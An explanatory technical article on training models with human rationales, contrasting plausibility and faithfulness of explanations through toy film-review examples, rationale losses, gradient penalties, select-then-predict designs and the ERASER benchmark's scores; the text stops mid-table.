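# Plausibility versus faithfulness when models are trained to match human rationales

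## What a rationale is, and the two standards it can be judged by

Rationale supervision trains a machine learning model on the reasons people give for an answer as well as on the answer itself. In text classification, the reasons are usually words that a person has highlighted. For photographs they may be marked regions, and for harder questions they may be full sentences. Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021), in *Teach Me to Explain*, count 65 datasets of such reasons for language tasks alone. Researchers use them to improve a model's predictions, to train models that explain themselves, and to check how closely a model's explanation agrees with a person's. But an explanation can agree with a person's and still be a false account of how the model reached its answer.

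### One film review

A human rationale is the part of an input that a person marked, or the text a person wrote, as the reason for the correct label. For example, in the invented review "Spielberg has made another enjoyable film," an annotator highlights "enjoyable" to justify the label "positive."

A classifier may reach the same label using a different word. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, fitted a simple classifier to sentences from film reviews and looked at the words with the largest weights. The positive words included "enjoyable" and "masterpiece", but also "spielberg", because many of Steven Spielberg's films have had good reviews. Among the negative words, the name of the action star Steven Seagal had more weight than "failure". Such words are shortcuts, meaning that they are associated with a label in the training data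 without being a reason for it. A shortcut often doesn't reduce accuracy while new reviews resemble the old ones, but if Spielberg makes a bad film, the classifier may label its reviews positive.

Wang and Culotta's classifier adds up a weight for every word in the sentence and applies the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), to the sum *s*. The result is a probability, which is the classifier's confidence in the positive label. With made-up weights of 2.0 for "Spielberg", 0.5 for "enjoyable" and zero for every other word, the sum is 2.5 and the confidence is 0.92. Removing "enjoyable", the word the annotator chose, would lower the confidence only to 0.88, while removing "Spielberg" would lower it to 0.62.

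Ordinary training does not penalize this. A training loss measures how far a model's outputs are from their targets, and training adjusts the weights to reduce it. One common loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct label. For this review it is 0.08, and it would still be 0.08 if the two weights were swapped. Rationale supervision often adds a second term, a rationale loss, which penalizes differences between the human rationale and the model rationale.

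A model rationale is the explanation that a model, or an explanation method, gives for the model's prediction. Anyone can read the toy classifier's rationale off its weights, but researchers have to extract a large neural network's rationale by other means. Many networks compute attention weights, which set how much each token (a word or piece of a word) contributes to a later step of the computation, and the tokens with the highest weights can serve as the rationale. But by that stage the network has already mixed information from the surrounding text into its representation of each token. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) suggest in *ERASER* that this mixing is why attention weights are generally an unreliable guide to what a prediction depended on.

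An attribution method scores how much each input feature influenced a prediction. Input gradients measure how much the output would change if a feature changed slightly. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which treats the model as a black box. LIME deletes random sets of words, records the model's output on each altered copy, and fits a small weighted sum to those outputs, counting the copies nearest the original most heavily. The weights in that sum are the scores.

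### Plausibility and faithfulness

The usual definitions of the two standards come from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, in which Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) took the terms from earlier work and argued for keeping them separate. Plausibility is how convincing a rationale is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. Researchers usually measure plausibility as overlap with human rationales. Measuring faithfulness requires experiments on the model, such as erasing the rationale from the input and checking whether the prediction changes. The scores called comprehensiveness and sufficiency are based on this idea.

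A rationale can meet either standard without the other. For the Spielberg review the four combinations look like this:

| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| **Plausible** | The rationale is "enjoyable", and the prediction depended on "enjoyable" | The rationale is "enjoyable", but the prediction depended on "Spielberg" |
| **Implausible** | The rationale is "Spielberg", and the prediction depended on "Spielberg" | The rationale is "another", but the prediction depended on "Spielberg" |

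Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about rationales that are plausible but unfaithful. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. An unfaithful explanation that was also implausible would at least put the judge on guard. Plausible but unfaithful rationales are easy to produce. A separate text generator trained on explanations people wrote will produce convincing sentences, with no guarantee that they describe the model. The step-by-step reasoning that language models write has the same weakness. *State over Tokens* (2025) points out that the text may lay out a valid path to the solution that is not the computation the model performed.

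An implausible but faithful rationale can be useful because it exposes a shortcut. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into atheism and Christianity with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME showed that it relied on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier was only 57.3% accurate on a separate collection of web pages about the two subjects. A second version, trained after many such words were removed, did worse on the newsgroup posts (88.6%) but better on the web pages (69.0%). Crowd workers who compared explanations from both classifiers mostly picked the second, which generalised better, although test accuracy alone would have favoured the first.

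The same researchers ran a smaller test with photographs. They trained a classifier on 20 pictures, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. Then they showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After seeing explanations that highlighted the snow, only three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. There was no comparison group, so answering the same questions a second time may account for some of the change, though probably not most of it. The explanations were useful because they showed that the classifier relied on snow, which is a poor reason to call an animal a wolf. Explanations from a system that had learned to highlight the animal's face would have hidden this fault if the classifier still used the snow.

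An explanation can also help people without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words when its prediction is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with it because the sensible-looking highlights accompany the correct predictions, but every highlight would misrepresent what the model used. For this reason, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) treats utility, whether an explanation helps its user reach a goal, as a separate standard from plausibility and faithfulness.

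How, then, should anyone test faithfulness? Jacovi and Goldberg rule out human judgement of the explanation's quality: if people already understood the model well enough to judge, they would not need the explanation. They also observe that existing tests lean on three assumptions, none of which they fully endorse:

- Two models that make the same predictions reason in the same way, so a method that explains them differently is unfaithful.
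- A model that makes similar decisions on similar inputs reasons similarly about them, so their explanations should be similar too.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently, so erasing the important parts should change the prediction.

It is easier to use these assumptions to show that a method is unfaithful than to show that it is faithful. Any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out, and a determined critic will find an input where the omission shows. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore call strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and ask for degrees of faithfulness instead. A method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for question answering, or on some kinds of input but not others. In the toy example, "Spielberg" is only a mostly faithful rationale, since "enjoyable" did raise the confidence from 0.88 to 0.92.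 The degree of faithfulness has proved hard to measure. Sun still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly and the available tests may capture different aspects of it.

### Explaining a label and explaining a prediction

Human rationales cannot show whether a model's rationale is faithful, because annotators explain why the correct label is correct, not why a particular model chose its label. Usually they have no model in front of them. Their highlights also depend on the instructions they receive. In *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization* (Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko, 2007), the guidelines for positive film reviews asked annotators to mark the passages that counted most as reasons to see the film. Annotators did not have to mark everything and could skim plot summaries. Another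 sentiment project, which Tan (2021) compares with this one in *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations*, asked for all the words that reflect the sentiment. Two sets of highlights for the same task can therefore differ simply because the instructions did.

A human rationale may also not always be faithful to the person's own reasoning. Tan cites psychological research in which people reported their own mental processes inaccurately, and studies of admission decisions in which people used legitimate information to justify preferences based on race. People can also explain labels that are wrong. In Zaidan and colleagues' data, four passages that one annotator marked as support for a positive verdict overlapped with passages that another marked as support for a negative one. In one of them, the reviewer wrote that a film comes together "even with its numerous flaws", so the passage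 contains both praise and criticism.

When a model's prediction is correct, the two questions may happen to have the same answer. The answers differ most clearly when the model is wrong. In a second invented review, "Spielberg has made a boring film", the word "boring" has a weight of −1.0. The sum is 1.0, so the toy classifier predicts a positive review with a confidence of 0.73. The human rationale is "boring", which explains the correct label but counted against the classifier's prediction. A system that had learned to reproduce human highlights perfectly would show "boring" as the reason for a positive prediction. The faithful rationale is "Spielberg", which no annotator would have marked. Jacovi and Goldberg also keep correct labels out of faithfulness tests because an explanation method has to work on a model's mistakes as well as its successes.

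*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes a subtler version. In its imagined example, a reviewer finds a film about the history of Iran interesting and is "disappointed" only that it is so short. A model wrongly classifies the review as negative because of the word "Iran", and would classify it as positive if the word were "Hawaii". But the part of the model that selects the rationale has learned from human highlights, and people avoid giving a country's name as a reason, so it selects "disappointed". Training on human rationales has made the explanation less informative, because the error now looks like an innocent misreading of one word when its cause was an association between a country and bad reviews.

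Overlap with a human rationale can be a misleading measure even when the model is right. Wiegreffe and Marasović point out that if a review contains "great" twice and the annotator marks only one, a model may reasonably have used the other. An exact comparison of positions would count that as a disagreement.

### From better classifiers to the right reasons

Explanation was not the original purpose of training on rationales. Zaidan and colleagues wanted classifiers to learn from fewer labelled examples, and thought that highlights would help a learning algorithm find the relevant words. One of them marked up 1,800 film reviews, at an average of 8.55 passages each. For every marked passage they made a contrast example, a copy of the review with that passage deleted, and required the classifier to be less sure of the label on the copy than on the original. For a positive review **x** and its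 contrast example **v**, the requirement is

**w** · **x** − **w** · **v** ≥ µ

where **w** is the classifier's list of word weights and µ is the desired margin. The classifier could violate the requirement at a cost. With 1,600 training reviews, accuracy on 200 test reviews rose from 88.5% to 92.2%, and highlights on only half of the training reviews were enough for 91.7%. For three of the four annotators in a timing study, marking rationales along with the label took roughly twice as long or a little more.

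In a classifier that adds up word weights, the left-hand side of the requirement is in effect what the deleted words contributed. The training therefore acted on the prediction itself, by pushing the classifier to give weight to the words people had marked. It did not forbid weight on other words, and doing so might have reduced accuracy. When Zaidan and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier on the highlighted passages alone, it did worse than one trained on reviews with those passages cut out. A word that nobody marked is not necessarily a shortcut. The classifier produced only a label, so there was no explanation to judge for faithfulness. Researchers later applied the word "rationale" to models' own explanations as well. Jacovi and Goldberg oppose this usage because it attributes human intent to the selection of words.

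A decade later, *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) set out a larger hope, for models whose implicit rules generalize well and conform to what experts know about the problem. Its method penalizes a model for being sensitive to features that an annotator has marked as irrelevant. The paper argues that if explanations faithfully describe a model's behaviour, then constraining them to match expert knowledge should bring the behaviour closer to that knowledge too. If the explanations aren't faithful, a model can satisfy the constraint by changing its explanations alone. The main question for any system trained on human rationales is therefore whether the training changed what its predictions depend on or only the explanations it gives.

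## What a rationale loss rewards in four kinds of model

Most systems that learn from human rationales minimize a sum of two losses:

L = L_task + λ · L_rationale

The task loss is the ordinary loss for the labels, and λ sets the weight of the rationale loss relative to it. *A survey on Concept-based Approaches For Model Improvement* (2024) gives a more general version, with a third term that encourages explanations people can interpret. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) still uses the two-term form, adding each of several rationale losses separately to an image classifier's ordinary loss. One penalizes any importance that an attribution method assigns to pixels outside the object. Another compares the whole map of importance scores with the object's outline.

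Training lowers the total loss by adjusting each parameter according to the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter changes. If the rationale loss does not depend on a parameter, its gradient there is zero, so the rationale loss cannot change that parameter whatever the value of λ. The effect of the rationale loss therefore depends on which parameters it can change and whether the prediction uses them.

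### One review and three predictors

Suppose a positive film review contains the word "great", which an annotator highlights, and the word "Spielberg", which is a shortcut. Let x1 be 1 if "great" is present and 0 if someone has removed it, and let x2 record the same for "Spielberg". A small predictor gives the probability of a positive label as

p = σ(w1·x1 + w2·x2)

where σ is the logistic function. The sum inside the brackets is the log-odds of a positive label. Three settings of the weights give the same log-odds of 4 for this review, and so the same confidence (0.98) and the same task loss (0.02). They differ in what happens when "great" is removed or is the only word left:

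| Weights (w1, w2) | Full review | Without "great" | Only "great" | Comprehensiveness of "great" | Sufficiency of "great" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0 |
| (2, 2) | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| (0, 4) | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.48 |

Comprehensiveness is the drop in confidence when the rationale is removed, and higher values count as more faithful. Sufficiency is the drop when only the rationale is kept, so lower values are better. This predictor gives a confidence of 0.50 when it has no evidence. "Great" is therefore a faithful rationale for the first predictor, half of the explanation for the second, and a false explanation for the third.

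If every positive review contained both words, ordinary training from zero would raise both weights equally and end near (2, 2). Rationale supervision is supposed to move the weights towards (4, 0).

### A separate extractor

In the simplest design, the extractor is a second model with its own parameters. It gives "great" a score s1 and "Spielberg" a score s2, both between 0 and 1, and a common choice of rationale loss is

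L_rationale = −log s1 − log(1 − s2)

The rationale loss is smallest when s1 is 1 and s2 is 0, which is what the annotator marked. Neither w1 nor w2 appears in the loss, so its gradient with respect to the predictor is zero. Each training step updates the extractor from the rationale loss and the predictor from the task loss. Training the two models separately would give the same result.

The extractor can therefore match the annotator perfectly while the predictor's weights are (0, 4). Users would see "great" highlighted, but removing it would not change the confidence, and keeping only "great" would lower the confidence from 0.98 to 0.50. With weights of (4, 0), the same highlight would be faithful, but not because of the rationale loss. With (2, 2), the highlight would leave out a word that contributed as much as "great".

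*UNIREX* (Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2022) includes a design of this kind as one option, with two separate language models. The paper notes that the extra capacity can help the extractor produce plausible rationales. The framework adds other losses for faithfulness because the loss for matching human rationales updates only the extractor.

### Shared encoders and supervised attention

Many systems connect the two parts more closely. An encoder converts each token into a list of numbers, its representation, and two small output layers use these representations, one to predict the label and the other to mark the rationale. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) describes one such system, which classifies the prompts that users send to a language model. Training adjusts the balance between the label and rationale losses along with the model's other parameters.

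Here the rationale loss does affect parameters that the prediction uses, but it can leave the prediction's dependence on "Spielberg" unchanged. Each token's representation might record both which word it is and whether "Spielberg" occurs anywhere in the review. The rationale layer can then use the word's identity to mark "great", while the label layer uses the presence of "Spielberg" to predict a positive review, and both losses will be low. Training on rationales has probably made the encoder represent "great" more distinctly, which may make the word easier for the label layer to use, but the rationale loss doesn't require the label layer to use it.

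A model whose attention matches the human rationale can still base its prediction on other words, even though supervising attention seems more direct because attention weights are part of the computation that leads to the label. Suppose the label layer reads an attention-weighted average of the token representations, and the rationale loss pushes all of the attention onto "great". In an extreme case, earlier layers have mixed the tokens so thoroughly that every representation is the same pair of numbers, (x1, x2). The average is then (x1, x2) whatever the attention weights are. A label layer with the weights (0, 4) produces log-odds of 4·x2, so the prediction depends only on "Spielberg" even though the attention fully agrees with the annotator. Real networks mix their tokens less completely, and the extent to which this can still happen in them is an empirical question.

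*Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (2024) reports an experiment that trained a classifier's attention to match human rationales on sentences from film reviews. It compared several attribution methods with those rationales before and after this training. On a scale where 100 is a perfect ranking of the tokens, agreement for the attention weights themselves rose from 35.6 to 78.6. Agreement for another common method, which multiplies each input by its gradient, went from 50.7 to 50.6. The exception was ALTI, which traces how information passes between tokens through the layers; its agreement rose from 59.0 to 64.5. None of these methods perfectly records what the model used, but if the model had really shifted its reliance to the highlighted words, one would expect agreement to rise for more than one method besides attention.

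Results on accuracy are mixed too. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) fine-tuned four small language models on 14 versions of six datasets, with and without an added loss on the last layer's attention weights. The added loss improved average performance on six to eight of the 14 versions, depending on the model. The largest gain they highlight is for the encoder BERT on recognising sentences that contain an argument. Its F1 score rose by 14% when the test topics were new and by 1% when they were familiar. The gain on new topics is indirect evidence that the model relied less on the vocabulary of particular topics.

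The cases without a gain are harder to interpret. Kamp and colleagues point out that the model may already have relied on the highlighted words, or the training may have steered it away from shortcuts that were helping its score. They also discuss an earlier finding that supervised attention worked better than a second output layer for rationales. One possible reason is that the label task does not fully use what the shared parameters learn from the rationales.

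### Penalizing the gradient of the prediction

Ross and colleagues avoided a separate explanation altogether and put the penalty on the prediction's own input gradients. For one training example, their loss is

L = −log ŷ_c + λ₁ Σ_d [A_d · ∂(Σ_k log ŷ_k)/∂x_d]² + λ₂ Σ_i θ_i²

Here ŷ_k is the predicted probability of class k, and c is the correct class. A_d is 1 if an annotator marked feature d as irrelevant to this example and 0 otherwise. The middle term sums the log-probabilities over the classes and penalizes the square of that sum's gradient with respect to each irrelevant feature. The last term discourages large parameters. The method does not penalize the gradients for relevant features. Those gradients should be small when the model is confident, and nobody knows in advance how large they should be.

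In the film review, "Spielberg" is the irrelevant feature. With two classes, the sum is log p + log(1 − p), and its derivative with respect to x2 is w2·(1 − 2p). At a confidence of 0.98, the squared derivative is 14.9 for the weights (0, 4), 3.7 for (2, 2) and zero for (4, 0). The task loss on this review doesn't change if w1 + w2 stays the same, and the penalty is smallest when w2 is zero, so training drives w2 to zero and moves the weight to "great". In this model, "Spielberg" affects the log-odds at the same rate everywhere, so a weight of zero means that the word has no effect on any review.

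The original experiments suggest that the penalty can do the same in a small neural network. In one, Ross and colleagues added a small gray square to a random corner of each picture in a standard set of handwritten digits. The square's shade indicated the digit in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. An ordinary network got 99.6% of the training pictures right but only 55% of the test pictures. When the penalty covered the squares, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the level the same network reached on unaltered digits. This recovery is much better evidence than a tidier explanation would have been, because a network that still depended on the shade would have kept making mistakes.

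In another experiment, they built small images that each followed two rules, one about the corner pixels and one about the top row. With ordinary training, the network always learned the corner rule. Penalizing reliance on the corners made it switch to the top-row rule, and 50 annotated images, 0.2% of the data, were enough if every training batch included some of them.

The weight λ₁ takes some care to choose. The usual method is to pick the value that gives the best accuracy on held-out data, but if those data contain the same shortcut, that value may leave the shortcut in place. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the two losses are about the same size. With λ₁ far above that level, their model did no better than guessing. In the experiments of *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, the loss on importance outside the object was sometimes a hundred times smaller than the classification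 loss, so a similar formula may have had much less influence there. The two losses can also conflict. In the toy example, the task loss raises w2 whenever a positive review contains "Spielberg", and the penalty lowers it again. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) argues that this kind of conflict can leave an image classifier stuck at a bad solution.

A more basic weakness appears when the predictor is not linear. If we replace w2·x2 with 4·tanh(10·x2), where tanh is an S-shaped function that levels off at 1, and set w1 to zero, this term is almost exactly 4 when "Spielberg" is present, and the confidence is 0.98, as before. But the curve has levelled off by x2 = 1, where its slope is about 0.0000003, so the penalty is almost zero. Removing the word still lowers the log-odds by 4 and the confidence from 0.98 to 0.50, as it did for the linear predictor with weights (0, 4). The gradient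 correctly measures the effect of a tiny change in x2, which is almost zero, but removing the word changes x2 from 1 to 0.

Marking "Spielberg" as irrelevant in reviews that do not mention him would not penalize this predictor either. The curve is steep at x2 = 0, but the confidence there is 0.50, so the factor 1 − 2p is zero, and so is the penalty. Penalizing the slope of the log-odds alone would work here, but training could then settle on 2 + 2·tanh(10·(x2 − 0.5)), which is nearly flat at 0 and 1 and rises by 4 in between. Since x2 is always 0 or 1 in a review, neither penalty would affect the steep part.

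Ross and colleagues acknowledge that input gradients can be zero far from the decision boundary. In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) studied the consequences for training, using a regression with two features, one of them a shortcut. They required the slope with respect to the shortcut to be exactly zero at every training point. They proved that, unless the fitted function is very smooth, it can still change when the shortcut does, by an amount that grows with the size of the shortcut's change. Similarly, a small neural network's decision boundary did not depend on the shortcut at the training points but curved between them. Strong smoothing straightened the boundary, but that much smoothing can reduce accuracy.

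Their alternative is to alter the irrelevant features during training and still require the correct label. In the toy example, this means deleting "Spielberg" and recomputing the task loss. The tanh predictor's loss rises from 0.02 to 0.69, so it is now penalized for relying on that word.

Heo and colleagues compared the approaches on a harder version of the digit experiment, in which half of each picture showed the digit and the other half showed a decoy that indicated the label. The halves swapped places at random, and in the test pictures the decoy indicated a random other label. Ordinary training reached 15.1% accuracy and the gradient penalty 72.5%. Training on the worst alterations a search could find reached 67.6%, and combining that with the gradient penalty reached 96.9%. The gradient penalty alone made the network less sensitive to the decoy, but apparently to the digit as well.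 Training on alterations alone left the network too sensitive to the decoy, probably because there are too many ways to alter half a picture for training to cover them all.

So the gradient penalty often changes behaviour, but not always for the better. The same comparison included photographs of skin lesions, where about half of the harmless lesions had a coloured patch beside them. With the penalty on the patch, accuracy on harmless lesions without a patch rose from 55.9% to 67.1%, but accuracy on cancers fell from 79.6% to 63.2%.

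### Predictors that see only the rationale

A select-then-predict model deals with the shortcut by withholding it. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, introduced an influential version for reviews of beer. An extractor reads the whole review and selects some of its words, and a predictor estimates the rating from those words alone. Training minimizes

(predicted rating − true rating)² + λ₁ · (words selected) + λ₂ · (breaks in the selection)

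The last two terms keep the rationale short and favour phrases over scattered words. Each word is either selected or not, so the choice can't be adjusted gradually. The extractor therefore assigns probabilities to possible selections, and training samples a few and makes those with a low total loss more likely. Lei and colleagues used no human rationales in training, yet the words their model selected to explain a beer's appearance rating nearly always came from sentences about appearance.

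Let z1 be 1 if the extractor selects "great" and 0 otherwise, and define z2 the same way for "Spielberg". The log-odds become w1·z1·x1 + w2·z2·x2. Without human rationales, this loss does not favour "great" on our review, because selecting it with w1 = 4 gives the same loss as selecting "Spielberg" with w2 = 4. Both rationales would be faithful, but only "great" would be plausible.

If we add a rationale loss that makes the extractor select "great" and leave out "Spielberg", the gradient of this loss with respect to w1 and w2 is zero, as with a separate extractor. But the loss now affects what the predictor computes, because it changes the predictor's input. With the weights (0, 4), the predictor receives only "great", its confidence is 0.50 and its task loss is 0.69, so training on the task loss raises w1. The weight on "Spielberg" can stay at 4 without doing any harm, because the predictor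 never receives that word.

This only works if the predictor is cut off from the rest of the text. If it received the extractor's internal representations of the selected words, the representation of "great" could carry information about "Spielberg", as it did with supervised attention. FRESH, a simpler system that Jain and colleagues introduced in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020), keeps the parts separate. A first model learns the task from full texts, and an attribution method scores how much each token affected its predictions. An extractor uses the scores to select words, and a new classifier learns the task from those words alone, as plain text. Training the stages separately also avoids the sampling that makes joint training difficult. The attribution scores may describe the first model poorly, but this does not make the final rationale unfaithful, because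 the final classifier receives only the selected words.

Neither design explains why the extractor selected those words. In the mixed review "Spielberg has made a great film with a boring ending", an extractor might select "great", but select "boring" if the review did not mention Spielberg. The predictor would use either word sensibly, yet changing the director's name would flip the label. The highlighted word is faithful to the predictor but omits the name, which decided the outcome. In more extreme cases, the selection can act as a code for the label.

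Human rationales may even encourage this. Annotators mark the words that support the correct label, so to match them on a mixed review, the extractor has to determine whether the review is positive before selecting a word. If "Spielberg" helps predict the label in the training data, it also helps predict which words the annotator highlighted. The rationale loss then rewards the extractor for using "Spielberg" as a shortcut, even though the predictor no longer receives that word.

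*Why do you think that?* (Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych, 2020) narrows this gap by using one network both to select the rationale and to predict the label. The network processes each sentence of a document separately, along with any question or claim, and scores every possible label. The sentence with the highest score for any label becomes the rationale, and that label becomes the prediction. Other sentences can't affect a sentence's scores, so the network selects a sentence only because it has the highest label score.

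In this model a rationale loss has to affect the prediction, because it raises the correct label's score on the sentences that people marked, and those scores determine the prediction. When the task was to check claims against Wikipedia articles, adding the loss raised the F1 agreement between selected and marked sentences from 79.7 to 91.9, but label accuracy only from 90.1% to 90.7%. For film reviews, which often contain evidence for both verdicts, label accuracy rose from 60.6% to 85.8%. Glockner and colleagues nevertheless consider the rationales from unsupervised training more trustworthy, because the model selects them purely for their usefulness to the task. They have a point, since an unsupervised selection can reveal a shortcut in the data that a supervised one may hide. But both are faithful in the same limited sense, that the prediction depends only on the selected sentence. Neither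 shows which words in that sentence mattered, so if it is "Spielberg has made a great film", we still can't tell whether the model relied on "great" or "Spielberg".

### When matching people changes the computation

Training a model to match human rationales changes what its predictions depend on if the rationale loss affects the predictor, through its parameters or its input, and if the predictor cannot satisfy that loss while still depending on the shortcut. The linear predictor with a gradient penalty meets both conditions. The tanh predictor, with the same loss formula, fails the second because a flat curve satisfies the penalty as well as a zero weight does, so the predictor can still depend on the shortcut.

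The condition is usually expressed as a requirement that the explanations be faithful. A result from models that answer questions about pictures fits this. Ying, Hase and Bansal (*VISFIS*, 2022) found that predictions were more accurate when explanations were both plausible and faithful, but not when they were only plausible. This is a correlation across individual predictions, so it does not prove that faithful explanations caused the higher accuracy.

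However, an attribution method must still be faithful after training, and only a test on the trained model can show whether it is. Input gradients describe the linear predictor well, so someone who tested them on it would have had good reason to trust them. But once a loss acts on the gradients, training can also find predictors that the gradients describe badly and that score just as well.

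## The ERASER benchmark and its separate scores

Before 2020, researchers studying explanations for text models mostly chose their own datasets and measures, which made methods hard to compare. In July 2020, DeYoung and colleagues presented a common benchmark, ERASER (Evaluating Rationales And Simple English Reasoning), at the ACL conference. It brings together seven datasets in which people marked the evidence for each label, and it defines two groups of scores, one for agreement with the human rationale and one for faithfulness.

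### Seven datasets and their annotators

All seven datasets existed before ERASER, and they differ greatly in length and in how much of the text people marked. The shares below are for the training data. Cohen's κ measures agreement between annotators. It is 1 if they agree perfectly and 0 if they agree no more often than they would by chance.

| Dataset | Task | Average length (tokens) | Share marked | κ |
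|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | Say whether a treatment raised, lowered or did not affect an outcome in a clinical trial | 4,761 | 1.3% | not measured |
| BoolQ | Answer a yes/no question from Wikipedia text | 3,583 | 6.6% | 0.62 |
| Movie Reviews | Label a review positive or negative | 774 | 9.4% | 0.71 |
| FEVER | Say whether a text supports or refutes a claim | 327 | 20.0% | 0.85 |
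| MultiRC | Judge a proposed answer to a question about a passage | 303 | 17.4% | 0.73 |
| CoS-E | Choose the answer to a common-sense question | 28 | 26.6% | 0.62 |
| e-SNLI | Say whether one sentence entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another | 16 | 27.3% | 0.74 |

Evidence Inference had the most expert annotators. Lehman, Barzilay and colleagues hired 16 doctors for it (*Inferring Which Medical Treatments Work from Reports of Clinical Trials*, 2019). Ten wrote questions about full trial reports, answered them and marked the passages that supported the answers. Three others answered the same questions and marked their own passages, and the last three checked the results and rejected 7.1% of the marked passages. The right passage depends on the question as well as the article, since a drug can improve one outcome in a trial and leave another unchanged.

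For *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) showed crowd workers a premise, a hypothesis and the correct label, and asked them to highlight the words they considered essential to that label. If the premise entailed the hypothesis, workers had to highlight at least one word in the premise. If the two sentences contradicted each other, they had to highlight at least one word in both. If the label was neutral, they could highlight words only in the hypothesis. A pair with no highlights in the premise is therefore always neutral, so a system that learns to reproduce the highlights also learns to reveal part of the label through their position.

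Relevant words are sometimes left unmarked. Zaidan and colleagues, for example, had not asked for every relevant passage. DeYoung and colleagues therefore paid people to mark all the evidence in some of the film reviews, trial reports and BoolQ articles. In the validation set of film reviews, the share of text marked rose from 7.5% to 19.1%. A model that found this additional evidence would have seemed wrong when compared with the original highlights.

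The agreement figures are respectable, but some come from small samples (24 documents for FEVER), and the procedures differed between datasets. For film reviews, BoolQ and e-SNLI, DeYoung and colleagues compared each annotator with a majority vote that included the annotator's own, which raises the measured agreement. Annotators also differ in how much they mark. In Zaidan and colleagues' study, one annotator marked about five passages per review and another about eleven. Of the first annotator's passages, 91% overlapped with text marked by at least one other person, but the first annotator's highlights overlapped with only 40% of the second's. Because people differ this much, we can't expect a model to match a human rationale exactly.

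### Scoring two explanations of one review

An invented 20-word review reads, "Spielberg has made a great film about the sea, and the cast is simply wonderful from first scene to last." An annotator marks "great" and "is simply wonderful". As in the earlier examples, the predictor adds up word weights. "Spielberg" has a weight of 2, "great" and "wonderful" have a weight of 1 each, and the other words have a weight of zero. The log-odds are 4, so the predictor's confidence in a positive label is 0.98.

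Two explanations rank the 20 words by importance, and the top four words in each ranking are its rationale. The first explanation comes from an extractor trained on human highlights. It ranks "great", "wonderful", "simply" and "cast" highest, followed by "film" and "is", and puts "Spielberg" in the bottom half. The second ranks words by the predictor's weights, so "Spielberg", "great" and "wonderful" come first. The other 17 words all have zero weight. Suppose the tie-break puts "cast" fourth, "simply" eighth and "is" tenth.

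Token F1 counts the words that the model rationale R shares with the human rationale H:

precision = |R ∩ H| / |R|  recall = |R ∩ H| / |H|

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Three of the extractor's four words are among the annotator's four, so its token F1 is 0.75. The four words ranked highest by weight include only two of the annotator's, "great" and "wonderful", so their token F1 is 0.50.

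Intersection-over-union (IOU) F1 applies the same formula to spans, which are unbroken stretches of text. The IOU of two spans is the number of tokens in both divided by the number in at least one of them, and a model's span counts as a match if its IOU with a human span is above 0.5. The extractor selected three spans. "Great" matches exactly, "simply wonderful" has an IOU of 2/3 with "is simply wonderful", and "cast" matches nothing, so precision is 2/3, recall is 1 and IOU F1 is 0.80. The ranking by weights selected four single words. Only "great" matches, because "wonderful" has an IOU of 1/3 with the annotator's phrase, so IOU F1 is 0.33.

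AUPRC needs no cut-off. It is the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall after each word going down the ranking. One common version averages the precision at each position where a human-marked word appears. For the extractor, those positions are 1, 2, 3 and 6, which gives (1/1 + 2/2 + 3/3 + 4/6)/4 = 0.92. For the ranking by weights, they are 2, 3, 8 and 10, which gives 0.49.

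The faithfulness scores require running the predictor again. If m(x)_j is its confidence in the class j that it predicted for the text x, then

comprehensiveness = m(x)_j − m(x without R)_j

sufficiency = m(x)_j − m(R alone)_j

Deleting the extractor's four words leaves "Spielberg" in place, and the confidence falls only from 0.98 to 0.88. Keeping only those four words also gives 0.88, so comprehensiveness and sufficiency are both 0.10. The four words chosen by weight do much better on both scores. Deleting them lowers the confidence to 0.50, for a comprehensiveness of 0.48, and keeping only them leaves it at 0.98, for a sufficiency of 0.

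These results depend on the choice of four words. For explanations that rank tokens, DeYoung and colleagues therefore repeat the test on the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens and average the drops. If r_k is the set of tokens up to bin k and |B| is the number of bins, the averaged comprehensiveness is

(1 / (|B| + 1)) · Σ_{k=0}^{|B|} [m(x)_j − m(x without r_k)_j]

The sum starts with an empty set, r_0, so five bins give six terms. Averaged sufficiency keeps each r_k instead of deleting it. In a 20-word review, rounding up, the bins contain 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10 words:

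| Drop in confidence | Empty | Top 1% | Top 5% | Top 10% | Top 20% | Top 50% | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
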